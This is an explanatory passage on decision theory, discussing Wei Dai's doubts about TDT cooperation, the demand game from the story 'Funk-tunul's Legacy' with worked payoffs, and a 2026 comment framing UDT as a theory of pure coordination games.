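Dai also doubted that TDT agents care about each other at all. If a TDT agent could take over another one without bad consequences for itself, it would. It cooperates in the blind game because its own defection would coincide with its opponent's, not because it cares about its opponent. TDT agents also stop cooperating when they are rare, whereas agents that cared equally about everyone would continue.

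The commenter then suggested how something like caring might follow from the right decision theory. In the commenter's example, a TDT agent has just woken up, knows nothing about the world, and has its utility function in a sealed envelope. Before opening the envelope, it could commit to cooperating with every other agent that ever wakes up in this situation, which would probably raise the expected utility of all of them. An agent that had made this commitment wouldn't kill a sleeping TDT agent to steal five dollars, even if it could get away with it.

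Behind the envelope, the agents don't yet know how their goals differ, so they are closer to cousin_it's players with a shared utility function. But they must commit before they know what they want, and Dai's two programs in 2009 already knew whether they wanted paperclips or staples. The commitment also does nothing about the CDT agents, who never make it and can still profit from it whenever nobody can identify them.

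### "Funk-tunul's Legacy" and the demand game

Dai raised the question of identification in a comment on "Funk-tunul's Legacy", a LessWrong story about agents who play a bargaining game. Two players each name a number. If the numbers add up to no more than 10, each player gets what it named, and otherwise both get nothing. When a "ceedeetee" agent, which follows CDT, meets a 9-bot, which always names 9, it reasons that it should name 1, because any higher number would get it nothing.

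Dai asked how a CDT agent can tell what kind of opponent it is facing, and what stops CDT agents from hiding what they are, either by evolution or by choice. He added that the answers can determine whether TDT and its relatives do better or worse than CDT, and cited the child born with CDT as a case where TDT and its relatives do worse.

A calculation shows how much recognition matters in this game. Let n be the share of 9-bots, and suppose that CDT agents name 5 when they meet each other. If they can recognise a 9-bot, the average payoffs are:

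- CDT agent: 5(1 − n) + n = 5 − 4n
- 9-bot: 9(1 − n)

The 9-bots do better than the CDT agents until they make up 80% of the population, when everyone averages 1.8. If the CDT agents can't recognise them, a CDT agent that always names 5 averages 5(1 − n), where n is the 9-bots' share of the population. This is better than naming 1 as long as n is below 0.8. The 9-bots then get nothing, because 5 + 9 is more than 10. So a 9-bot needs its opponents to recognise it, unlike a CDT agent in the blind prisoner's dilemma, which has to go unrecognised.

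Anthony DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) explains why better decision theories might not settle games like this. When two agents have different goals, there is no "we" that could choose a fair division. Each has a reason to commit to a large demand before learning the other's, since an agent that waits can no longer influence the other's choice. If both demand 9, both get nothing. Predicting the other player doesn't necessarily help. Dai noted that early versions of UDT lose the demand game to a human because the UDT agent unintentionally simulates the human. A human who expects this can demand 9 and leave the agent to settle for 1.

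### Seventeen years later

A 2026 comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* replies to Dai's original three-player game. It begins "17 years later, I think I finally understand what's going on here" and gives an explanation close to cousin_it's from 2018.

The comment argues that the mathematical versions of UDT developed since 2009 were attempts to solve pure coordination games, in which everyone has the same utility function and only needs to work together. It gives three examples. *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014) treats all of an agent's decisions as moves by one player in a single game. The other two are memoryless Cartesian environments and the fixed points of provability logic, which Fallenstein used to construct "evil" problems.

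The class includes Newcomb's problem and the problem of the absent-minded driver, who has to take the second exit on a motorway to get home but can't remember, on reaching an exit, whether it is the first or the second. The driver may decide twice, but has the same goal both times. The prisoner's dilemma isn't in the class, because the players disagree about the outcomes in which only one of them cooperates.

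This is a better answer to Dai than Yudkowsky's first reply, which excluded the game because different algorithms could face different payoffs for the same move. The new criterion doesn't mention algorithms, so a CDT agent could accept it too. But besides the mixed games, it excludes a prisoner's dilemma between two exact copies with different goals, which was one of the cases TDT was supposed to handle well. TDT still recommends cooperating there, but this rests on the assumption that the two copies are linked, not on a proof that UDT gets the best result for everyone.
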